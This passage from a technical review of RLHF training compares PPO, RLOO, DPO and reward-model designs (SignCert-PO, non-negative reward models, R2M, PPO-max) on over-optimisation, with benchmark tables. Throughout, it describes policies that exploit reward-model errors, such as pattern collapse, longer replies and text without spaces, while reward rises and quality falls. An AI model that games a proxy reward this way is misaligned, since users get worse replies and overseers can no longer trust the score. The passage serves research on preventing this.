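They considered changes only to $w$, because testing every parameter would take a separate gradient for each reply. The shortcut seems reasonable because, when they randomly perturbed the whole reward model, replies with a larger radius kept their sign more often, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

The table gives the trained policies' win rates against reference replies. An 8-billion-parameter reward model judged the 1- and 1.5-billion-parameter policies, and GPT-4.1 Nano judged the others. The ensemble used three reward models with uncertainty weighting.

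| Task and policy | Supervised | Dr.GRPO | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

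On the instruction-following tasks, ordinary Dr.GRPO did worse than the supervised model, while SignCert-PO did better. The ensemble did worse than a single reward model on every summarisation task, which counts against Coste's more favourable results. Using larger reward models in the ensemble did not help.

The 39-point gain with Pythia 1B overstates how much SignCert-PO improved the best policy reached during training. Dr.GRPO reached 55.8% before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and finished at 60.0%. Stopping Dr.GRPO at its peak would therefore have closed most of the gap. A version of SignCert-PO that ignored the features still reached 54.3%, so much of the benefit came from discounting replies with small advantages.

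SignCert-PO did not replace the KL penalty. When the KL coefficient was 0.001, gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. The method helped most when the reward model had little training data. With 20 times as many training comparisons, Dr.GRPO had a win rate of 64.1%, against 56.1% for the best SignCert-PO setting. The team also chose each method's settings by its win rate on the evaluation prompts, which inflates the win rates of all the methods. A third automatic judge, from a different model family, gave lower win rates but the same ranking.

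The exact formula does not apply to PPO, because PPO has an advantage for every token, and each advantage depends on the critic as well as the reward model. Ono and colleagues derive an approximation for PPO but did not include PPO in their experiments.

### Two new designs for the reward model

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, change how a reward model forms its score. An ordinary reward model adds up hundreds or thousands of features with positive and negative weights. Theirs uses

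$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k \ge 0,\ \Phi_k \ge 0,$$

where $\theta_k$ measures how strongly factor $k$ is present in a reply and $\Phi_k$ is the factor's weight across all replies. Both are random variables whose distributions the model learns. Training maximises the likelihood of the annotators' choices, minus a penalty for departing from prior distributions that favour values near zero. The aim is for a few meaningful factors to determine each score, while incidental ones such as length get a weight close to zero.

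On a test set in which the worse reply is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 to 0.123. But accuracy on that set rose less than three percentage points from 33.6%, so the model still scored the worse reply higher in most pairs.

Duan's team then ran PPO on two 8-billion-parameter models. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 67.5% to 75.0% for the first model and from 62.1% to 62.3% for the second. These averages are calculated from the individual results because the paper's printed baseline averages don't match them. About two-thirds of the larger gain came from a single trivia test. GPT-4.1 rated the first model's replies after PPO better than its replies before PPO in 50% of comparisons and rated them equal in 28%.

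Two human experts also judged 50 pairs. On average they preferred the PPO model in 51% and the original in 31%. One expert preferred the original in 42% of pairs and the other in 20%. With so few pairs, the PPO model's lead could be due to chance. The comparison also didn't include a model trained by PPO with an ordinary reward model, so it doesn't establish that the new design was responsible for the lead.

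*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, which updates the reward model as the policy changes, whereas the non-negative reward model stays fixed. R2M's reward model takes the policy's internal activations for each reply as input, along with the text. After every policy update, it takes the highest- and lowest-scoring replies in each group as a new training pair and learns to score them further apart. This training uses no new human labels and, to save computation, updates only the output layer and the part that processes the activations.

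With Llama 3 8B as the policy and RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO, R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses an automatic judge, from 28.4% to 34.5%. The activations seem to matter. Updating only the output layer, without them, gave 31.0%, and on Reddit summaries it lowered the win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%, while R2M raised it to 81.6%.

Because R2M labels its own training pairs, it cannot directly detect its own errors. If it overrates lists and a list scores highest, the update raises the list's score further. Huang and colleagues argue that random errors cancel out over many pairs, but a shared bias does not. R2M's accuracy on held-out comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset still rose from 72.3% for the original reward model to 78.6%, which suggests that no such feedback loop dominated these runs. But GPT-4 produced the labels in that dataset, so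 the gain is not evidence that R2M agrees more closely with people.

### Retraining on what the policy now writes

Retraining the reward model can also correct for the policy's drift. Ono's team tested off-policy corrected reward modelling, which gives more weight to comparisons that resemble the current policy's output. In a summarisation test with Pythia 1B, training in three rounds of 100,000 samples and retraining the reward model between rounds raised Dr.GRPO's win rate from 21.0% to 57.6%. Adding SignCert-PO gave 62.3%, slightly more than the 60.0% from SignCert-PO alone. The two methods seem to prevent much of the same damage, though the retraining results come from a single seed and a simulated judge.

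Collecting new human comparisons, as Anthropic did for its weekly retraining in 2022, can correct a bias that reweighting old ones cannot. But theory suggests that each round will add less than the one before. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, if 1% of replies suit a given prompt, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.26 standard deviations in gold reward. Three further rounds of 10,000 raise that limit by 0.21, 0.11 and 0.08. The model assumes that knowing the quality of one reply doesn't help predict another's. Real reward models generalise between replies, so well-chosen comparisons may allow larger gains than these figures.

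## A 7-billion-parameter chat model under ordinary PPO: the Fudan experiments

Besides repairing the reward model, researchers can limit over-optimisation by changing PPO itself so that it has less chance to exploit the reward model's errors. Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance tried this in 2023, when there was little open-source code for RLHF. They let an ordinary PPO run fail, tested many changes to it, and combined the best of them in a recipe called PPO-max.

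### The models and the data

The policy was based on OpenChineseLLaMA, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with extra training on Chinese text. Supervised fine-tuning made two passes over 400,000 single-turn and 600,000 multi-turn instruction examples, with a batch size of 1,024 and a peak learning rate of $9.5 \times 10^{-6}$.

For PPO, the team used 20,000 queries about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness, though most experiments ran on a random subset of the Chinese data. The policy generated 128 replies at a time and trained on them in batches of 32, so one pass over the replies took four gradient steps. The learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for the policy and $1.65 \times 10^{-6}$ for the critic. The GAE parameter $\lambda$ was 0.9, below the common default of 0.95, which made early tokens depend even more on the critic.

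The Chinese reward model was trained on 30,000 comparisons by professional annotators, and the English one on 160,000 of Anthropic's comparisons. Both had obvious faults. In the Chinese test pairs where the model's scores differed most from human judgements, it gave higher scores to longer replies, often with invented facts. The English model gave low scores to replies that admitted a lack of information. When a user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry, the annotator preferred a reply that asked what kind of dish it was, but the reward model gave a higher score to one that confidently described a rice porridge.

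Accuracy on held-out comparisons was a poor guide to how well a reward model would work in PPO. After 200 training steps, about a fifth of a pass through the data, both reward models were about as accurate as after a full pass. Yet PPO gave unsatisfactory results when it started from the 200-step version.

One possible reason is that accuracy measures how often the better reply scores higher, but not by how much. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model gives a policy's replies nearly equal scores, training is slow however accurate the ranking is. A reward model stopped early may well give scores this close together, since further training tends to push them apart, but Zheng and colleagues did not report the gaps. They also used the reward model to initialise the critic, so the damage could have come through the critic instead.

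### How the run collapsed

Under ordinary PPO, the reward rose and the training losses converged smoothly. But the win rate against the supervised model did not keep up with the reward, and neither human judges nor GPT-4 found that higher-scoring policies behaved better. The policy had undergone pattern collapse, settling on a few patterns that earned unusually high scores. Its replies became uniformly longer, its self-perplexity fell, and its KL divergence from the supervised model grew.

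The policy and critic losses did not reveal the collapse because neither measures the quality of the replies. At the first gradient step on each batch, PPO's objective equals the average advantage, which is close to zero whenever the critic predicts well. The critic's loss measures how well the critic predicts the proxy reward, and it can fall during a collapse because repetitive replies are easier to predict.

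The distribution of rewards was more informative than the average. It kept the same shape while training was stable and developed a long tail after the collapse. Kwa's theorem concerns heavy-tailed rewards for replies written by the reference model, so a long tail in the rewards of a collapsed policy is not evidence for them.

*Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar failure in a smaller chat model, based on Microsoft's phi-1.5 and trained with PPO on 300,000 instructions. With two of the instruction sets, including real user queries, reward kept rising late in training while the win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, fell.

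### Why self-perplexity falls when quality does

Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximises a reward model's score gives all its probability to the highest-scoring reply to each prompt. Its self-perplexity is then 1, whether or not that reply is good. Falling self-perplexity therefore shows that the policy is concentrating on fewer replies. If the reward model scores those replies too highly, quality falls at the same time.

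Self-perplexity, length and KL divergence are closely related. For replies of $T$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = T\,\big(\log \text{PPL}_{\text{ref}} - \log \text{PPL}_{\text{self}}\big),$$

where both perplexities are measured on the policy's own replies, one using the reference model's probabilities and the other the policy's. Suppose the reference perplexity stays at 4 while self-perplexity falls from 4 to 3. The KL divergence rises from zero to 29 nats if replies are 100 tokens long, and to 58 nats if they are 200. Longer replies and lower self-perplexity both raise it, so a simultaneous change in all three is not three independent pieces of evidence.

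None of these measures uses the reward model's score, so they can reveal a collapse that the average reward does not show. A pattern that the reward model overrates raises the average reward just as a real improvement would, but it also changes what the policy writes. In the Fudan run, the measures shifted sharply when reward and human judgement diverged, so they are more useful for detecting a collapse promptly than for predicting one.

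Changes in length and perplexity also produce false alarms, because all of the PPO variants, including the stable ones, showed similar changes early in training. In another 7-billion-parameter run, described in *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024), length also rose with reward at first. Zheng and colleagues gave no threshold at which to stop training.

Perplexity can also move the other way. In a follow-up paper, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), Wang, Zheng and colleagues from the same group alternated PPO with updates to the reward model. In the fourth round, reward kept rising while perplexity rose and then fell slightly. On helpfulness prompts, human judges preferred the supervised model's reply in 12% of comparisons, up from 2% in the third round.

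Similar measures are now routine. The *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's widely used training library, lists KL divergence and an entropy estimate among PPO's logged metrics. The entropy estimate sums the negative log probabilities of all $T$ tokens in a reply, so it equals $T\log\text{PPL}_{\text{self}}$. If replies grow from 100 to 200 tokens while self-perplexity falls from 4 to 2, the estimate stays at 139 nats. Dividing it by reply length would reveal the fall.

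### Limiting rewards and advantages

The first group of changes restricted the numbers that PPO learns from. Reward scaling, which divides each score by a running standard deviation, made no visible difference. Dividing all scores by the same number does not reduce an overrated reply's relative lead over the others.

Normalising and clipping the reward had more effect. This replaces each score $r$ with

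$$\tilde r = \text{clip}\Big(\frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma_r},\,-\delta,\,\delta\Big),$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. If the mean is 1 and the standard deviation 0.5, replies scoring 1.1, 1.3 and 3.0 have normalised scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 4. With $\delta = 0.3$, the last two both become 0.3, so the policy gains nothing from the extreme score.

Training was then stable throughout the experiment, but the monitoring measures kept drifting upwards, and Zheng and colleagues expected a longer run to collapse too. Clipping slows the collapse but does not prevent it, because the overrated reply still scores above average and PPO continues to reinforce it. Looser limits led to higher rewards late in training but not to better replies in human evaluation. A tight limit also discards real differences in quality, since the replies scoring 1.3 and 3.0 end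 up with the same score.

Normalising and tightly clipping the advantages had much the same effect but was harder to tune. Applying several limits at once could also backfire, because changing the advantages conflicted with clipping the critic's loss. The team therefore recommended a loose limit on rewards and a direct constraint on the policy.

### Keeping the policy near its starting point

The most effective constraint was a KL penalty at every token, with a coefficient of 0.05. It corrected the late drift and allowed much longer training. Replies improved considerably even though the policy changed little, with the KL divergence staying close to zero. Weaker penalties gave higher rewards and more drift.

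Anthropic's coefficient had been only 0.001. Differences in reward scale make coefficients hard to compare between teams, but clipping makes the comparison easier. If every normalised reward lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, a policy can gain at most $2\delta$ over the reference model. For its penalised reward to be no worse than the reference model's, its KL divergence must satisfy

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2\delta}{\beta},$$

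where $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient. With $\delta = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the limit is 12 nats. At $\beta = 0.001$ it would be 600, which is hardly a limit at all. Clipping and the penalty therefore work better together than separately, because without a cap on the reward, a high enough score can pay for any amount of drift.

The team also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens and so might be expected to counter falling self-perplexity. The bonus needed a cap, and changing that cap by 10% made training fail. Unlike a KL penalty, an entropy bonus rewards any variety, including nonsense. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the highest possible entropy is 10.8 nats per token, compared with 1.4 for text with a perplexity of 4. Even when properly tuned, the bonus had no clear advantage over the KL penalty.

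Changing the clipping range for the importance ratio made little difference and did not stabilise training the way the KL penalty did. This fits how clipping works, because it limits only how far the policy has moved since the last batch. But the paper's appendix describes ratio clipping as an alternative to PPO, so the run that collapsed may not have used it. If so, "ordinary PPO" in these experiments was weaker than the usual algorithm, which includes clipping.

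In another test, the team used the reference model as the old policy in the importance ratio throughout training. Training began to fluctuate only late in the run. Adding a KL penalty made training even steadier but produced a worse final policy.

### Preparing the critic and the policy

PPO's first updates depend on a critic that has never predicted rewards for partial replies. Zheng and colleagues therefore froze the policy and trained the critic alone until its loss was close to zero. This made later training more stable, and they recommended it instead of gradually increasing the learning rate. The final results were similar whether the critic started from the reward model or the supervised model.

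Later experiments support training the critic first. *EVPO* (2026) applied PPO to two puzzle games and found that 200 steps of critic-only training improved the results. Ignoring the critic for the first 25 or 50 steps and using the batch's average reward instead also improved them, which suggests that an untrained critic can be worse than none.

*T1* (2026), a paper on agents that work in a computer terminal, reports the critic's explained variance,

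$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(\hat R - V)}{\text{Var}(\hat R)},$$

where $\hat R$ is the reward that followed and $V$ is the critic's prediction. A perfect critic scores 1, and one that always predicts the same number scores 0. Without preparation, the critic started at −33.6, so its errors varied almost 35 times as much as the rewards themselves. It was below zero for 30 of the 58 logged steps. A critic trained in advance settled between 0.71 and 0.86. The two runs also used different training tasks, so preparation may not explain the whole gap.

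The policy's starting point mattered far more than the critic's. When the team skipped supervised fine-tuning and ran PPO directly on the pretrained model, the model's language ability deteriorated severely, and it received lower rewards than the policy that started from the supervised model. PPO can reinforce only replies that the policy generates. If a pretrained model gave a usable answer once in 10,000 attempts, one would appear about every 78 batches of 128 replies. The reward model would also have to score many replies unlike those it was trained on. The manual for Swift, an open-source training toolkit, also tells users to fine-tune a pretrained model before RLHF.

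### PPO-max and its results

PPO-max combines these components:

- rewards normalised with running statistics and then clipped
- a KL penalty at every token
- a critic that starts from the reward model and trains alone before PPO begins
- a clipped loss for the critic
- a limit on the overall size of each gradient
- a small store of recent replies, so that little of the training data is off-policy
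- a term that continues training on pretraining text, as in InstructGPT

Not all of these components had been shown to help. Limiting the gradient, for instance, had no detectable effect when tested on its own. The team also did not remove the components from the full method one at a time, so the experiments do not show which are necessary.

A 10,000-step run with PPO-max stayed stable. The team then had people compare replies from the PPO-max and supervised models on new prompts. For the English models, judges preferred the PPO-max reply on 62% of harmlessness prompts and the supervised reply on 5%. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 44% and 30%. Leaving out ties, PPO-max won 93% of the harmlessness comparisons but only 59% of the helpfulness ones. The Chinese model also improved on both.

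GPT-4's ratings mostly agreed with those of the human judges, but showed a larger gain in helpfulness. The PPO-max replies are often longer in the published examples, so a preference for length may explain some of the difference. GPT-4 also compared the models with ChatGPT on harmlessness. With PPO-max, the share of prompts on which GPT-4 rated ChatGPT's reply better fell from 45% to 24% in English and from 37% to 29% in Chinese.

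These comparisons show that PPO-max improved on the supervised model, but they don't show that it produces better replies than ordinary PPO stopped before its collapse. Zheng and colleagues say they aimed for stability more than final performance. They also list the single model size, limited preference data and narrow range of evaluations as weaknesses, and they still lacked a measure that could predict quality during training.

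The model did worse after PPO on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese across 52 subjects. Training on pretraining text as well made the drop smaller. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on a family of Chinese and English models, describes PPO with a similar pretraining term. Scores on C-Eval fell only slightly, from 60.9 to 60.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 63.7 to 63.0 for the 20-billion-parameter one.

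### Which parts other teams used

The group's code repository, *MOSS-RLHF* (2023), includes the training code and both reward models but not the Chinese supervised model used in most of the tests, so outsiders could not repeat those tests exactly. They could try the same ideas on their own models, and many of the components appear in later recipes. The table compares two of them.

| Recipe | Training the critic alone | KL coefficient |
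|---|---|---|
| PPO-max | Until its loss was near zero | 0.05 in the main test |
| *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) | 50 steps | 0.04 |
| *Baichuan 2* (2023) | 20 steps | 0.2, falling to 0.005 |
| *InternLM2 Technical Report* | 50 steps | 0.01 |
| *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) | None | 0.001 |

Ouyang and colleagues also found an intermediate optimum when training InstructGPT. Human ratings were best with a KL coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at 0 and 2.

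There was less agreement on the other components. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes an open-source training library, recommends normalising both rewards and advantages, while *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) normalises only the advantages. The InternLM2 team did not normalise advantages or clip the critic's loss, and its training was still stable. The team also found that a critic started from the reward model did better after about 20 iterations than one started from the supervised model, whereas the Fudan team had seen little difference. Teams have succeeded with parts of PPO-max, but these results do not reproduce the whole recipe or its rankings.

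The Fudan group revised its view of the KL penalty six months later. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on Anthropic's comparisons and found that, on average, they favoured the rejected reply in about a quarter of the pairs. Many of those pairs were probably mislabelled, since GPT-4 agreed with the label in only 16% of the 500 validation pairs where the models disagreed with it most strongly.

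The group then ran PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model without a KL penalty. With ordinary reward models, KL divergence rose sharply late in training and perplexity fluctuated. When the reward models were instead trained with the labels of the suspect pairs reversed or softened, KL divergence rose steadily and perplexity stayed fairly stable. The KL penalty in the first study had apparently compensated in part for errors in the preference data.

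The InternLM2 team also attributed its stable training partly to repairs of the reward model. After each of three rounds of PPO, the team compared replies from early and late in the run to find patterns the policy had begun to exploit. Adding 20 to 100 preference pairs that targeted a pattern was enough to largely stop the reward model from favouring it.

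## PPO against simpler methods on dialogue data

The Fudan group made PPO more stable by adding parts to it. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), led from the AI company Cohere, argues instead that RLHF does not need PPO's critic, clipping or token-by-token actions. In one experiment on Anthropic's dialogue data, the paper's simpler methods beat PPO by more than 20 percentage points. But other teams have trained on the same data and found that PPO works well.

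### REINFORCE and its leave-one-out form

REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, treats a whole reply as one action. It moves the policy in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $R$ is the penalised reward, $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters and $b$ is a baseline, so that $R - b$ serves as the advantage. The baseline reduces noise without changing the average direction. The probabilities of all replies add up to 1, so

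$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)] = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y\mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0,$$

and any baseline that does not depend on the reply itself cancels out on average.

The simplest baseline is a running average of all rewards so far in training, but it ignores the prompt. If the average is 2 and four replies to a hard question score 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0, training makes all four less probable, even the best. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) instead samples $k$ replies to each prompt and compares each one with the others:

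$$A_i = R(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i} R(x,y_j).$$

| Reply | Reward | Average of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 0.6 | +1.2 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| D | 0 | 1.2 | −1.2 |

Every token in a reply gets that reply's advantage. The estimate is unbiased because each baseline leaves out the reply it applies to (*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, 2026). Comparing each reply with the average of all four, as Dr.GRPO does, would only multiply every advantage by 3/4, which has much the same effect as a lower learning rate.

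RLOO needs no critic, so it keeps three models in memory instead of four. It also has no importance ratio, which, according to Lambert, lets other algorithms take several gradient steps per batch. According to *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), the chat model Llama3-Nemotron-70B-Instruct was trained with RLOO.

### The Cohere results

For the main dialogue experiment, Ahmadian's team fine-tuned Llama 7B on the preferred replies in Anthropic's data, then trained it with each method, using the same reward model and a KL coefficient of 0.1. GPT-4 compared the resulting models' replies with the dataset's preferred replies on 1,000 test prompts.

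One of the methods, vanilla policy gradient, falls between PPO and REINFORCE. It keeps PPO's token-level actions and critic but sets $\lambda$ to 1 and drops clipping and the importance ratio.

| Method | Win rate | Held-out perplexity | Average reply length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 32.0% | 40.4 | 16.5 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 52.3% | 39.0 | 39.1 |
| REINFORCE with running-average baseline | 55.3% | 27.2 | 47.2 |
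| RLOO, two samples | 62.2% | 29.2 | 58.6 |
| RLOO, four samples | 64.1% | 27.6 | 60.6 |
| DPO | 61.9% | 33.8 | 104.4 |

RLOO with four samples has a win rate 32 points higher than PPO's. Switching from PPO to vanilla policy gradient adds 20 of those points. Treating the reply as a single action, as REINFORCE does, adds only three more, and RLOO's extra samples and better baseline add the other nine. Perplexity is nearly the same for PPO and vanilla policy gradient, which both work at the token level, but drops by 30% with REINFORCE. The main cause of PPO's low win rate is therefore probably not the main cause of its high perplexity.

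The gap was smaller in the team's other experiments. With Pythia 6.9B on the same dialogue data, PPO's win rate was 29.2% and four-sample RLOO's was 43.7%. On Reddit summaries, the rates were 67.6% and 77.9%.

PPO also achieved lower reward on test prompts than vanilla policy gradient, REINFORCE or RLOO. It was worse at raising the reward it was trained on, whereas when training collapsed in the Fudan experiments, reward rose but quality did not. Ahmadian and colleagues did not study over-optimisation, so their results don't show which method works best with a flawed reward model.

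### The critic, lambda and clipping

Ahmadian and colleagues attribute PPO's weaker results to its critic, whose errors bias the updates when $\lambda$ is below 1. Researchers accept this bias in robotics and games because it reduces the noise in the updates. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that updates to a fine-tuned language model are less noisy, because the model chooses among few tokens. After the first token, their supervised Llama model put about 60% of the probability on the most likely token at each step, and more than 90% on the top 16.

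To test the idea, the team ran PPO with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward rose with every increase. At $\lambda = 1$ the critic still serves as a baseline, but its errors add only noise to the update and no longer bias it. The result supports the diagnosis, though it is based on training reward rather than judgements of the replies.

Clipping mattered much less. It affected under 5% of the loss on average, and switching it off left the reward about the same or slightly higher. However, the team took only two gradient steps on each batch, and clipping cannot affect the first. Clipping could matter more in runs that take many steps per batch.

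Even that 5% may be partly due to rounding errors. Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), a post on adding RLOO to the TRL library, reports that with a common 16-bit number format, the probabilities computed when the model wrote a reply differed slightly from those computed when training processed it again. These differences made PPO clip about 3% of the data. The RLOO code, which kept PPO's clipped loss but used one ratio for the whole reply, discarded 20% to 40%.

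The post's own example gives a ratio of 12.2 for one reply because it adds up ten token probabilities from the first pass and only nine from the second, not because of rounding. With the same nine tokens in both, the ratio would be about 0.98.

### Perplexity against a supervised baseline

The Cohere perplexity table omits the supervised model, so it cannot show how much fluency any method lost. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) gives that baseline for the same base model and dialogue data. Its method, reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), repeatedly fine-tunes the policy on its own best-of-n samples, which raises the reward using only supervised learning.

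| Model | Reward | Held-out perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B before fine-tuning | −0.435 | 4.78 |
| Supervised model | 0.772 | 3.78 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.16 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.47 |
| RAFT, best of 8 | 2.143 | 3.92 |
| RAFT, best of 32 | 2.294 | 4.03 |

PPO raised perplexity by 10% with the stronger penalty and by 18% with the weaker one. Both PPO models still predicted the preferred replies better than Llama did before fine-tuning. The second PPO model and the best-of-8 RAFT model reached nearly the same reward, but the PPO model's perplexity rose about five times as much.

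Part of this difference may come from the team updating the whole model with RAFT but only a small set of added weights with PPO, a technique called LoRA. The team used LoRA because full PPO training did not fit in its GPUs' memory. The comparison is therefore good evidence that PPO can raise reward a lot with a modest increase in perplexity, but weaker evidence that RAFT is inherently better.

These figures can't substitute for the supervised model's perplexity, which is missing from the Cohere table. Both teams measured perplexity on preferred replies from the test data with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, but these values are near 4 and Cohere's are between 27 and 40. The teams must have prepared the text or averaged the results differently. On Cohere's measure, the supervised model could have scored close to RLOO's 27.6 or well below it.

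### Studies in which PPO did well

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The team, mostly at Tsinghua University, asked why DPO was winning academic benchmarks when leading chatbots used PPO. It identified three settings that improve PPO:

- normalising the advantages in each batch
- using large batches, of 512 replies instead of 64
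- letting the reference model slowly follow the policy, as a moving average of its weights

The team added these one after another. The dialogue column gives the score from a reward model not used in training, and the code column gives the share of introductory programming problems solved within five attempts.

| Model | Dialogue score | Code problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.532 | 38.6% |
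| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| + normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% |

The settings determined whether PPO helped or did harm on code, but they hardly mattered on dialogue, where basic PPO already achieved over 90% of the final gain. Missing one of these settings is therefore unlikely to explain PPO's poor dialogue results at Cohere.

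GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's replies to the dataset's preferred replies on 57% of 100 prompts and called 21% ties. PPO won 58% and lost 13% against the supervised model, and won 42% and lost 30% against DPO. With so few prompts, the lead over DPO could be due to chance. Human judges also favoured PPO over DPO, by 45% to 29%.

Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer PPO. Suppose the reference model gives replies A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never writes reply C, and annotators prefer A to B. DPO's loss reaches its minimum when B's probability is zero, even if the policy writes C 90% of the time. PPO cannot produce this policy, because the KL penalty for writing C would be infinite. Real language models give every reply some probability, so in practice the penalty discourages such drift but does not rule it out.

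*OpenRLHF* also reports a successful run, in which a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was trained with PPO on 80,000 prompts, some of them from Anthropic's data. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model to the supervised model on 63.5% of 160 prompts, with a standard error of 3.8 points. It preferred the DPO model to the supervised model on 60.1%, so PPO clearly improved on the supervised model but did not differ reliably from DPO.

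### Summaries over four random seeds

Most of these results come from single runs. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) repeated OpenAI's work on Reddit summaries with three sizes of Pythia model and four random seeds for each, and published the failures as well. The task is not dialogue, but the results show how much PPO varies when the code stays the same.

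The 6.9-billion-parameter models did well, and GPT-3.5 preferred the best one's summaries to the human-written references nearly 80% of the time. Two of the four 1-billion-parameter runs over-optimised, reaching KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. One of these summaries began "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia" and continued without spaces.

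Both failed runs had a higher penalised reward than the successful runs of the same size, so PPO had optimised its objective but the reward model was wrong. The 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, which is worse than guessing, while the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter ones agreed on 73% and 77%. Policy size increased with reward model size in these experiments, so the small policy may also have contributed to the failures.

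Huang's team lists more than 20 implementation details to get right. For instance, dropout changes a token's probability from one pass to the next, so the importance ratio is no longer 1 before the first update. That may be why dropout destabilised the early GPT-2 experiments. A summary that doesn't end within the length limit gets a fixed reward of −1, because the reward model was trained to score only finished summaries.

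Hugging Face later trained RLOO from the same supervised and reward models. Its 6.9-billion-parameter version won 78.7% of comparisons with the references, as judged by GPT-4. The developers describe RLOO as competitive with PPO. On this task, the 10-point gap the Cohere team found therefore seems to depend on the implementation.

### How much of the disagreement is tuning

The DPO results allow a rough comparison of the two dialogue studies. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO beat the dataset's preferred replies 61.9% of the time in Cohere's study and 55% in Xu's, or 70% excluding ties. PPO beat them 32.0% of the time in Cohere's study and 57% in Xu's, or 72% excluding ties. Because the DPO results roughly agree, differences in the judge or the base model can hardly explain a gap of at least 25 points for PPO, so the PPO runs themselves must differ in some way.

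The learning rate probably doesn't explain the difference in PPO results, because the successful runs used rates both above and below the one the Cohere team chose. The team did try only two rates for PPO, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, compared with three for RLOO. The successful runs differ more from Cohere's in how long they trained. The step counts below are estimates from each study's batch sizes and number of prompts. The OpenRLHF estimate assumes a single pass through the prompts.

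| PPO run | Policy learning rate | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues, Llama dialogue | $10^{-6}$ | about 200 |
| *OpenRLHF* | $5\times10^{-7}$ | about 600 |
| Xu and colleagues, dialogue | $10^{-5}$ | over 4,000 |
| Huang and colleagues, summaries | $3\times10^{-6}$ | about 7,800 |

PPO has to train a critic, which takes time, while REINFORCE and RLOO don't use one. PPO's updates may have relied on a badly inaccurate critic for much of the 200-step run. The Cohere team's other two experiments ran longer, and PPO's deficit was smaller in both.

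The successful runs each had some protection against a bad critic. Xu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, which removes the bias that the Cohere team blames. Huang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95 but started the critic from the reward model. The OpenRLHF developers also started the critic from the reward model. They trained it alone at first, as in PPO-max, and gave it a learning rate 18 times the policy's.

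If this explanation is right, the two sides agree more than their titles suggest, because PPO with $\lambda = 1$, as Xu ran it, is close to what the Cohere team calls vanilla policy gradient. No study has varied training length and $\lambda$ together, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

The choice of preference data can matter more than any of PPO's settings. When Xu's team trained on only one part of Anthropic's dataset, PPO's dialogue score fell from 0.718 to 0.602, a drop nearly ten times as large as the combined effect of the three recommended settings. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, by one of the researchers behind *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, also says that variants of an algorithm usually differ less than the popular datasets do.

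### Reply length and the choice of judge

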